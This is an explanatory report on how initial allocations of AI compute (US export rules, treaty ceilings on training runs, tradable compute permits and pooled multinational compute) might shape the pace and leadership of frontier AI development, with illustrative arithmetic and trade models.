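# Initial compute allocation and the long-run path of frontier AI development

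## Compute, entitlements and three kinds of long-run change

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. Governments, treaty drafters and researchers have proposed rules for dividing it among countries, AI developers or kinds of work. Such a rule grants compute entitlements, which are rights to own or use a stated amount of compute. The initial allocation is who holds how much on the day the rule starts. It clearly matters to the holders, but it is much less clear that it affects how far and how fast the most capable AI anywhere advances.

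Suppose four developers share a stock of four million chips, each as powerful as an H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that analysts use as a yardstick. Under one rule, each developer receives a million chips. Under another, one developer receives 3.4 million and the other three receive 200,000 each. The engineers, published research and customers are the same in both cases. The question is how the two cases would differ ten years later.

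The favoured developer may pull far ahead of its rivals. Or it may lack enough good ideas to use all its chips and rent the surplus to its rivals, leaving everyone doing roughly the work they would have done under the equal split. The rivals may also copy its discoveries for much less than it paid to make them. Depending on which of these effects is strongest, the best system in the world after ten years could be better than it would have been under the equal split, worse or the same, and a different developer could own it.

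Actual holdings lie between the two cases. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a data release from the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimates are uncertain (DeepMind's ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million), but the largest holding is about three times the smallest, compared with seventeen times in the lopsided case. Even 200,000 chips are enough for serious research, since Epoch AI estimates that a million could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

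### What developers do with compute, and how to count it

The best-known use of compute is the training run that produces a finished model. Researchers first do smaller experiments to learn which methods are worth a full run. Running a finished model, which is called inference, also takes compute. Developers do this both for paying customers and for their own research, for instance to generate synthetic data for training the next model.

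*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which some $500 million went on the final runs of released models. At MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclose this spending, final runs took 23% and 12%. Final runs' share of the operations performed would probably be somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

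Serving customers uses compute that could otherwise go to research. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute that year and about $2.7 billion on inference. Anthropic's research share, the fraction of its compute that goes to making models more capable, was therefore roughly 60%. Two developers with identical entitlements can thus put quite different amounts of compute into advancing the frontier.

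Analysts count compute either as work done or as capacity to do it. The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step. Capacity is a number of chips, and a chip running for an hour gives a chip-hour. Denain and Wu's formula for the cost of a training run links the two:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision common in training. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak which a real job achieves, and 25% is the middle of the range that Denain and Wu assume for ordinary training. A chip-hour then yields about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. Now take a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which a United States executive order of 2023, since revoked, obliged developers to report. It needs some 112 million chip-hours, or between $170 million and $340 million at rents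 of $1.50 to $3 an hour. A developer with 200,000 chips could finish it in 23 days. The favoured developer would need 33 hours, supposing that anyone could make 3.4 million chips work on one run. (The sums are illustrative arithmetic on the stated assumptions.)

Since chips differ, a rule also needs a way to convert between them. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measure leaves out memory and the links between chips, on which inference depends heavily. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two holders with equal entitlements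 in peak operations could therefore differ greatly in what they can run.

It also matters whether the entitlement covers owning compute or using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, so a rule about ownership would reach Anthropic only through the companies it rents from. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Yet the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

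### Why a government can ration chips but not ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for governing compute because it has four properties that the other ingredients of AI mostly lack. Nineteen researchers wrote the paper, some of them at OpenAI.

Compute is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in a building that satellites can photograph. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else from it. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. Few firms make it. The market shares that Sastry and colleagues cite are now old, but the concentration persists. A single company in Taiwan still manufactures almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch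 AI also calculated that four chip designers took more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025.

Ideas lack these properties. Any number of developers can use the same training method at once, whereas only one can use a given chip at a time. Governments also can't easily restrict an idea once it has spread. Sastry and colleagues note that the United States tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

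This asymmetry is a large part of why the long-run effect of an allocation is hard to predict. The rule divides compute, but not what developers learn by using it. Suppose the developer with 3.4 million chips finds a training method that does the same job with half the compute. If the method gets out, each of the other three in effect has 400,000 chips, without a regulator granting it any more. Economists call such gains spillovers. Even without leaks, an entitlement fixed in operations does not fix a level of capability. As Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, scientific progress keeps lowering the compute that any given capability requires.

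Some data centres may be underground and hard to detect, and a photograph of one shows where the chips are but not how they are being used. It is therefore much easier to verify a limit on how many chips a country holds than a limit on what it does with them.

Sastry and colleagues list redistributing AI development within and across countries and changing the overall pace of AI progress as separate purposes that allocating compute could serve, though debates about compute often conflate them. To change the pace, they discuss a compute quota, which would limit how many AI chips manufacturers may produce each year, and a compute reserve, a public body that would buy up new chips and release them faster or slower. They add that a reserve would slow progress without reversing it, since existing chips would stay in use, the total would still grow, and algorithms and data would keep improving.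 The four developers pose the further question of whether redistribution can itself change the pace.

### Four features of an allocation rule

A description of an allocation rule can support predictions only if it states whether the rule caps total compute, who holds the entitlements, whether holders can trade them, and whether the rule restricts their use.

The cap on total compute comes first because it is the easiest to confuse with the division of compute among developers. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) contrasts cap-and-trade schemes for pollution, which limit total emissions, with credit programmes, which set a baseline for each company and let the total rise. The same choice exists for compute. If a treaty halves the world's chips and also shares them out equally, a later slowdown can't be attributed to equal sharing, because the halving might account for all of it. A fair comparison of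 two divisions holds the total fixed, as in the example of the four developers.

Compute entitlements can go to countries, developers, cloud companies or individual laboratories. If they go to countries, each country then divides its share internally, and nearly all of that share may go to one firm, even under a treaty that looks equal between countries.

If holders can freely sell or rent out their allocations, the initial division might last only weeks; otherwise it lasts until somebody changes the rule. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a proposal in which the state would cap total compute, auction permits and let the buyers resell them. The initial allocation would then already reflect what each bidder thought the compute was worth.

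A rule may let holders use their compute entitlement for any purpose or tie it to one kind of work. *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes limiting only consumer inference, on the ground that a blanket cap would damage research. Another rule could limit training but not consumer inference. The two rules would push the share of compute used for research in opposite directions, even if they covered the same number of chips with the same holders.

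### One division or many

An initial allocation may be the only one a rule makes, or the first of a series. The difference is large because the stock of chips grows so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling, the chips divided at the outset would make up a third of the total after one year, a ninth after two and under 4% after three. (With growth of 2.5-fold a year, the pace Epoch AI reports for quarterly additions since 2024, the last figure would be about 6%.) A one-time division of today's chips would therefore have to take effect early, through what the holders discover or earn while those chips are still a significant share of the total. An entitlement to a share of all future chips would continue to apply for as long as the rule stood.

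Shares also drift if nobody resets them. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the world total triples. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. The same growth rates can close a large initial gap. If one of the 200,000-chip developers quadrupled its stock each year while the favoured developer tripled its own, the gap of seventeen to one would close in just under ten years. Nobody could keep up either pace for a decade, but for a given gap, the closing time depends only on the ratio of the two growth rates, and a ratio of four to three is plausible.

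A continuing rule allocates compute repeatedly. *Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes a system inside Google that allocates several hundred thousand chips among the company's teams through a market with changing prices. Sastry and colleagues imagine a compute reserve that reviews the evidence every six months and might, after one review, fill only half of each outstanding order. Under a continuing rule, the formula for revising shares can easily matter more than the starting shares. If a regulator awards next year's chips to whoever made the most progress with this year's, an early lead compounds. If the regulator instead returns everyone to equal shares each January, no lead carries over through the chips themselves, though one may still carry over through knowledge and customers.

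### Delay, rate and end state

"It would change the future of AI" can mean several things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others. We can define a series of capability levels, spaced so that the frontier would take two years to reach each new level under the equal division. The aggregate path is the sequence of dates at which the most capable AI anywhere reaches those levels. The delay at each level is the date under the lopsided division minus the date under the equal one.

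If the delay in reaching each capability level never exceeds some fixed number of years, the unequal division of compute has caused a bounded delay. If the delay keeps growing without limit from one level to the next, the rate of progress has changed permanently. The end state has changed if a different developer ends up in the lead or the leading system is of a different kind, even if no dates have changed. These are working definitions, and the figures below, in which A and B are developers, are invented to show how the three kinds of change differ.

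| Level | Equal division | Bounded delay | Lower rate | Different end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | year 2, A leads | year 3, A leads | year 3, A leads | year 2, A leads |
| 2 | year 4, A leads | year 5, A leads | year 6, A leads | year 4, A leads |
| 3 | year 6, A leads | year 7, A leads | year 9, A leads | year 6, B leads |
| 4 | year 8, A leads | year 9, A leads | year 12, A leads | year 8, B leads |
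| 5 | year 10, A leads | year 11, A leads | year 15, A leads | year 10, B leads |

In year ten the frontier is at level 5 under the equal division, level 4 with a bounded delay and level 3 with the lower rate. In the last column it is at level 5 on schedule, but B owns the system and may have built it very differently than A would have. For example, B might let anyone download its model, while A would have kept its model closed. The lopsided division could also be faster than the equal one. The delays would then be negative, and the definitions would still apply.

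The columns for delay and lower rate are identical until year five. A study of only the first three or four years after a rule took effect would show a frontier one year behind, but not whether the gap would widen. This is a problem because nearly all the evidence on allocation rules is short-run.

One kind of change can also cause another. If a one-year delay affects only A, B may pass it, and a small change in timing would then determine who leads. A lower growth rate, if it fell far enough, might become a ceiling below the level that the equal division would have reached. Both would be different end states. But slower growth in compute does not by itself imply a ceiling. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a wall even if the leading developers' compute growth slows around 2029, since chips would still improve and companies could keep training new models with a fixed amount of compute.

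## Rules proposed or tried for dividing compute

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published probably the most detailed government scheme yet for dividing compute among countries. It set numerical caps on the AI chips that most of the world could install. The next administration dropped it before anyone had to comply, and the United States went back to deciding on exports licence by licence. Researchers have proposed treaties that limit single training runs, permits that companies could trade, and a pool of chips shared by several governments.

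### Country ceilings in the AI Diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive technology, also has authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion rule, divided the world into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could keep buying advanced chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, stayed under the existing strict controls. Every other country had a ceiling on its purchases of advanced chips.

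The Bureau measured compute in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. Each country had the same ceiling, whether it was India or Malta: 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. A government could get up to twice as much by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips.

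The ceiling applied to chips installed at any one time, so a broken or resold chip made room for another. Officials would presume in favour of each licence application until the country reached its ceiling, then refuse the rest. Every application needed a firm purchase order, so this amounted to first come, first served. If two companies each wanted 30,000 chips, the basic ceiling would have been too low for both orders, and the first to sign a contract would have had the better chance. Smaller buyers mostly didn't have to compete for room under the ceiling, because each could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, and the Bureau measured progress towards the ceiling by the chips it had licensed.

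A large data-centre company that passed a security review received its own allowance in each country where it operated, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that these allowances did not count against the country's ceiling. Each allowance rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in the first quarter of 2025 to 5.06 billion (about 320,000) in 2027. With three such companies, a country could have reached roughly a million chips, or twenty times its nominal ceiling.

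Companies from the United States and its 18 partners could apply for a broader authorisation to build almost anywhere. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power inside that group and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half at home. An American cloud company with two million H100s, for example, would have had to keep at least a million in the United States. It could have placed up to 500,000 outside the group, with at most 140,000 in any one country.

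The Bureau of Industry and Security set the company allowances to match clusters about twelve months, or one generation, behind those needed to train the most advanced models. It thus intended to delay most of the world by a limited time without affecting the frontier. The rule also required a licence to export the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not restrict published weights or access to models over the internet, so people in a country with a ceiling could have used the best models even though nobody there could easily have trained one.

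The rule did not cap the total number of chips worldwide, so chips that a Brazilian buyer was not allowed to buy could go to a buyer in Texas or Tokyo instead. As long as manufacturers could sell everything they made, the ceilings would mainly have moved chips from one place to another. If factories had spare capacity, refused orders would also have reduced the world total. Countries could not trade their allowances either, so a government with no use for its 50,000 chips could not sell the unused portion to a neighbour that had reached its limit.

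Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. The rule that replaced it in November 2026 states that the Diffusion rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The ceilings are therefore useful as a detailed design for dividing compute, but they offer no evidence of the effects of such a division.

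### American export rules at the end of 2026

American export controls now use licences, with no quota for each country. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to send them anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The second requirement dates from 2023, and the Bureau restated it in May 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that there were questions at the time about whether Chinese AI companies had been acquiring chips through operations in places such as Malaysia.

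The US government relaxed its policy on chip sales to China in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) agreed to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which covers Nvidia's H200 but not its faster successors. Unlike the Diffusion rule's ceilings, this test counts memory bandwidth as well as operations. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* connects the change to a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States before going on to China. President Trump had announced a month earlier that he would allow such sales in exchange for a quarter of the revenue.

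One of the conditions resembles a rule about shares. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a summary by the data-centre company Introl, lists a 50% volume cap that ties a product's sales in China to its sales in the United States. The Chinese allowance therefore grows whenever American customers buy more, whereas a fixed ceiling like the Diffusion rule's becomes a smaller fraction of the world total each year.

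The November rule, in force since the 19th, extends the controls on chips to their use. Chinese companies could not import these chips but had been able to rent them in foreign data centres. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, less than a sixtieth of an old country ceiling. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across linked data centres that share work, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one customer across them. The rule can also cover chips already in place if their owner later rents them to such a customer.

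Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for American companies operating there if the exporter reports the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees.

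Licensing divides compute in practice, although it gives nobody a right to a stated amount. An exporter must apply for a licence at 12 million TPP, and officials may refuse it. An American developer can buy as many chips as it can afford, while a Chinese developer must find a supplier whose application officials will approve.

### Ceilings on single training runs

Treaty drafters have generally tried to limit the size of training runs rather than the stock of chips. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, proposed that governments ban developing any system whose training exceeds an agreed number of operations. Later drafts differ widely on that number.

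The strictest proposed limit on training runs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would cap training at 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100s. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a cap of 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for running a model, about the peak output of 100,000 H100s. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) concentrates on enforcement, for example through chips with a built-in limit on operations. It also includes caps on chip production, which would restrict total compute as well as individual training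 runs.

An equal ceiling on each run is not an equal share of the total. Miotti and Wasil call their limit a global compute cap, yet a developer could do as many runs below it as its chips allowed. Take the lopsided division from the first section, in which one developer has 3.4 million H100s and three others have 200,000 each. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, one of the smaller developers could finish the largest legal run in under six hours and do about 1,560 of them in a year. The favoured developer would need 20 minutes and could do about 26,500. Everyone would face the same limit, and the ratio of seventeen to one would remain. (These figures assume 25% utilisation, as before, and that any number of chips can work on one run.)

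With a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations, the smaller developer would need 234 days for the largest permitted run, whereas the favoured one would need less than 14 and could have gone much further without the treaty. A high ceiling therefore mainly restrains the developer with the most chips. It narrows the gap between the largest models the two can train, but not the gap in experiments, synthetic data or service to customers. How much that remaining gap matters depends on whether the favoured developer can make up for the limit on its final run by doing many more small runs.

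A fixed ceiling also permits more capable systems as methods improve. If researchers halved the operations needed for a given result every year, after ten years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 10²⁷. The strictest proposal would then be as permissive as the loosest was at the start. MIRI's draft addresses this by restricting some AI research along with training, which would require governments to police research as well as chips.

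### Permits that companies could trade

The European Union has run a cap-and-trade market in carbon permits since 2005, giving some permits away and selling others. Three recent proposals would do something similar for compute, but they differ in what they limit and who would receive the money.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* covers only inference for consumers. Each year a regulator would give each large company a free allowance, which the paper calculates as

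A = O × B × C

O is the company's output, the number of operations it performs for its customers. The regulator might average this over two years, as the European carbon market does. B is a benchmark for the power one operation should use. Carbon markets often base theirs on 90% of average performance or on the best tenth of producers. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator could raise for a company running on hydropower or lower for one that broke the rules the previous year.

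Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of operations, the benchmark is 0.9 units of energy per operation, and C is 1. Both receive allowances for 90 units of energy. The first company needs only 0.8 per operation, so it uses 80 and can sell 10 or save them for a later year. The second needs 1.2 per operation and is 30 short. Even after buying the first company's surplus it must become more efficient, serve fewer customers or use allowances saved earlier. (The numbers are invented.)

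The formula is a weaker cap than its name implies. O follows each company's own output, which nothing limits, so allowances grow whenever companies serve more people. The benchmark pushes companies to use less energy per operation, but total operations can keep rising. The formula also preserves the existing division of compute, since the company with the most customers receives the most allowances. *AI Cap-and-Trade* defends this by arguing that equal allowances would force a company like OpenAI to turn users away. The alternative used in carbon markets, multiplying each company's past emissions by a factor below one, also favours incumbents.

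The scheme is limited to inference to spare research and for two other reasons. Inference brings in most of the revenue, so allowances for it would be worth buying, and a small but efficient company could earn money by selling its surplus. Inference also accounts for a large part of AI's emissions, a main concern of the proposal. Because the scheme would not ration the compute used to improve models, it could affect the frontier only indirectly, if developers had less revenue to spend on research or moved chips from serving customers to research.

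The paper supports the proposal with a small model. A company uses x operations. Its models' errors shrink in proportion to 1/xᵏ, where k measures how quickly more compute helps. It pays a cost a for each operation and can buy or sell allowances at a price b. The best choice of x is then

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, a company uses 10 units of compute if allowances cost nothing and about 7.1 if they cost 0.01. The formula doesn't include the company's initial allowance, so a company with a bigger one would use the same amount of compute and sell more of its allowance. But the model takes the price as given and covers one company in a single year, so it can't show what would happen to the price if the regulator gave every company more.

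*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026), an article on the World Economic Forum's website, proposes regulating training instead. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes, cap the compute available for them in a given period and issue permits that developers could trade. Independent evaluators would assign each developer a risk multiplier, so a developer with good safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Christoph would enforce the system with random audits and rising penalties. Revenue from permit auctions could pay for audits and testing in countries that can't yet afford them.

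With these multipliers, the regulator would fix the total amount of risk-weighted compute, but actual compute could be higher or lower. Suppose it issues permits for 10²⁷ risk-weighted operations. If every developer has a multiplier of 2, the permits cover five runs of 10²⁶ operations each. If safeguards improve and the multipliers fall to 0.5, the same permits cover twenty. A regulator may want this, but the evaluators would then influence both how fast the frontier advances and how compute is divided among developers.

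Christoph acknowledges that developers might split their work into pieces to stay below the threshold, and that monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research. The European emissions market also began badly, because regulators issued too many permits and the price collapsed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%. If regulators made the same mistake with compute, neither the cap nor the initial allocation would have any effect, because developers would already have all the permits they needed. With the world's AI compute tripling in a year, however, a cap that looked generous in January could limit developers by December.

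The most ambitious permit scheme appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Governments would cap the quantity of compute and robots and auction permits for them. *AI 2040* recommends this as part of Plan A, which it presents as a scenario. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and each keeps the means to destroy the other's compute as a deterrent to cheating. The world delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier.

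Plan A actually caps total compute, so it separates the question of pace from the question of division more clearly than the other permit schemes do. The long delay comes from the agreement to slow down. The catching-up comes largely from publishing research, and would probably happen even if the auction divided compute quite unevenly. With the same cap and the same openness, changing who won the permits might therefore make little difference to when the frontier advances.

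*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* includes state-issued permits for compute and robots in a survey of ways to share the gains from AI. In its framework, once AI can do all essential work, compute and other machines become the slowest-growing input to production, and their share of all income rises towards 100%. A government would collect part of that income if it sold the permits, but would leave it with the first holders if it gave them away.

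One political objection to Plan A is that the United States and China would have to trust each other to keep to the limit, and companies would have to publish the research that gives them their lead. Even the much milder *AI Cap-and-Trade* has to contend with the White House's position in 2025 that American companies "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". Another objection is that auctioning the right to own computers and robots would give the state great power over the economy, although Plan A is meant to prevent concentrations of power as well as human extinction. Its defenders would answer that the alternative is worse, because they expect an unrestrained race to end with humans losing control of AI or with a handful of people controlling everyone else. Someone who thinks that outcome unlikely has much less reason to accept the permits.

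### Pooled compute

Countries can also change the division of compute by pooling their resources. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, proposes that middle powers combine their compute, money and researchers to develop advanced AI jointly instead of each running a small national programme. The proposal needs no regulator to hand out entitlements and puts no limit on anyone outside the group.

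Pooling leaves the total unchanged but makes the largest single holding bigger. Twenty countries with 50,000 H100s each have far fewer individually than the leading developers. Together they have a million, about as many as Epoch AI estimated that Meta's frontier lab used in December 2025. Such a pool would have been awkward to build under the Diffusion rule, which set a separate ceiling for each country, so the partners could not have put all million chips in one of their countries. They would have had to link twenty sites or divide the work among them.

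A pool also needs a rule for dividing its compute. If partners receive computing time in proportion to what they paid, the richest country decides most of what the project works on. If a scientific committee chooses, a country may contribute a lot and get little of its own research done. The governments would have to negotiate many of the same questions that arise between rival developers.

### The designs compared

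| Design | Total cap | Who holds the entitlement | Trade | Limits on use | Has it bound anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule | No | Countries and approved companies | No | Few | No |
| US export licensing, late 2026 | No | Nobody; officials approve each case | No | Exempts recommender systems from the data-centre rule | Yes |
| Treaty ceilings on training runs | Usually not | Every developer, per run | No | Limit training; some also limit inference | No |
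| *AI Cap-and-Trade* | No fixed total | Companies, by output | Yes | Consumer inference only | No |
| Christoph | Yes, in risk-weighted units | Developers | Yes | High-stakes training only | No |
| Plan A | Yes | Buyers at auction | Depends on the auction's terms | Part of a wider agreement to slow down | No |
| Oxford blueprint | No | The partner countries jointly | No market needed | Joint AI development | No |

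Of these rules, only American export licensing has been binding. Chinese buyers have needed licences for advanced chips since October 2022, and data centres that rent to them now have to consider whether they need licences too. Google's teams work under a tradable allocation of chips, as the first section mentioned, but that is one company dividing its own property. Export licensing denies chips to some buyers and leaves everyone else free to buy more, so its record doesn't show what would happen if a government divided a fixed total differently.

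## When trade undoes the first division

If developers can sell or rent out their compute, the initial allocation may have little lasting effect on who uses it. Developers with the best uses for compute can buy or rent it from the others, whoever received it first. If this argument is right, the initial allocation changes how much money each developer has but not who does the work at the frontier.

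### From Coase to tradable permits

The argument goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who in 1960 wrote about disputes between neighbours. Suppose smoke from a factory costs the laundry next door $100 a day, and a filter would cost the factory $60 a day. If the laundry has a legal right to clean air, the factory installs the filter. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry pays it somewhere between $60 and $100 a day to install one. The factory ends up with a filter either way, and the law only decides who pays for it. (The figures are invented.)

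Economists call this the Coase theorem. It assumes that the neighbours can bargain at little or no cost, which Coase did not expect to be true in general. He argued that bargaining costs could delay the efficient outcome for a long time or prevent it, as Bleakley and Ferrie (2012) point out in *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*.

In 1972 David Montgomery proved a similar result for markets in pollution permits. Hahn and Stavins (2012), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call it the independence property. Where it holds, companies meet the cap at the lowest total cost, and their final use of permits doesn't depend on who received them at the start. Hahn and Stavins stress that this lets a government set the cap and leave legislators to hand out the permits to win support, without making the scheme dirtier or more expensive.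 The drafters of a compute treaty could likewise offer a reluctant country a generous share and expect it to sell whatever it didn't need.

Fowlie and Perloff (2008), in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, derive the result from a company's profits. Adapted to compute, the formula is

profit = V(k) + p × (E − k)

A developer is entitled to E units of compute, which trade at a market price p, and using k units is worth V(k) to it. If its entitlement is more than it uses, it sells the surplus, and if it is less, it buys the difference. Profit is highest at the k where one more unit would add exactly p to V. This k doesn't depend on E, because the entitlement adds pE to profit however much compute the developer uses. Using a chip-hour it already owns still costs the developer the price it could have sold it for.

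Fowlie and Perloff list zero transaction costs, full information and perfectly competitive markets among the conditions for trade to make the final allocation independent of the initial one. A compute market would also need buyers who can raise the money, sellers willing to sell to anyone, and a regulator who doesn't base future allocations on how developers use their current ones.

### Two developers and a hundred units

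Suppose developers A and B share 100 units of compute. A gets a value of 3√k from using k units and B gets √k, so A gets three times as much value from the same amount of compute. For both, each extra unit adds less value than the one before.

Trade continues until the last unit is worth the same to both. When A uses a units and B uses b, the last unit is worth 3/(2√a) to A and 1/(2√b) to B. These values are equal when a is nine times b, so A ends with 90 units and B with 10. The price is then about 0.158 per unit. The table is based on all trade happening at this price.

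| Starting units (A/B) | Final units (A/B) | A pays B | A's value after paying | B's value with the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 90/10 | 6.3 | 22.1 | 9.5 |
| 10/90 | 90/10 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

With trade, total value is 31.6 from either start. Without trade, it would be 28.3 from the equal start and only 19.0 from the start that favours B. Trade makes up for even a very bad first division, and the seller agrees to it because it gains too. B, for example, would get 7.1 from using all 50 of its units but gets 9.5 by selling 40 of them.

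The payment could still matter later. A is 6.3 better off if it starts with 50 units, and it could spend the difference on researchers or on next year's chips. The independence property covers only the use of compute in one round of trade, not what a richer developer might do afterwards.

### Where trade would stop

The next table changes one condition at a time. The totals leave out the cost of trading itself. (All the figures are illustrative arithmetic on the stated assumptions.)

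| Condition | A's final units from 50/50 | A's final units from 10/90 | Total value from 50/50 | Total value from 10/90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | 90 | 90 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Each unit traded costs 0.05 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Each unit traded costs 0.20 | 50 | 33 | 28.3 | 25.4 |
| B sets the price | 85 | 74 | 31.5 | 30.9 |
| A has only 5 to spend | 87 | 67 | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| No trade | 50 | 10 | 28.3 | 19.0 |

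When trading has a cost, A stops buying once the next unit is worth more to it than to B by only that cost. At a cost of 0.05 per unit, about a third of the free-trade price, A stops at 81.5 units whichever of the two allocations it starts with. The initial allocation still doesn't affect the final one, but if A starts with 10 units, it has to buy far more and so pays more in trading costs.

At a cost of 0.20, the starting point matters. From the equal split, the first unit would be worth only 0.14 more to A than to B, which is less than the cost, so they don't trade. From a 10/90 split, the difference is 0.42, so they trade until A has 33 units. Fowlie and Perloff cite two theoretical papers on how trading costs can make the starting point matter. Robert Stavins showed in 1995 that it can matter if the cost of trading one more unit varies with the size of the trade. Juan Pablo Montero later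 showed that it can matter even with a constant cost if companies don't know whether regulators will approve their trades. A compute treaty that required an official to approve each transfer would create the same uncertainty.

Buying compute already takes some effort. In *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, Salmon (2025) describes an AI company's chief operating officer phoning Amazon Web Services or CoreWeave, which rents out chips, to ask for a price. Comparing offers is difficult because a buyer might accept several kinds of chip, each at a different price.

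**Market power.** A seller with no competitors can hold some compute back to keep the price up. If B starts with 90 units and sets a single price, it does best by selling about 64 at 0.174 each, whereas under free trade it would sell 80 at 0.158. When A and B start with equal amounts, B has less to sell and A needs to buy less, so A ends up closer to 90. Hahn and Stavins, in *Why cap and trade should and does have appeal to politicians*, give market power as one obvious reason the independence property can fail.

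In the lopsided case from the first section, the favoured developer has 85% of the chips, so it would be almost the only possible seller. It might also hoard chips to keep rivals from training competing models, because hoarding could cost it less than letting them catch up.

**Limits on borrowing.** A needs 6.3 to buy all the compute it wants if the initial division is equal, and 12.6 if it is unfavourable. If A can raise only 5, it ends with 87 units in the first case and 67 in the second. The outcome therefore depends on whether investors will lend to a developer based on what it could do with more compute. Salmon mentions the risk of agreeing to supply future compute to AI companies that lose billions of dollars a month. No one may be willing to take this risk on a developer with good ideas but no revenue.

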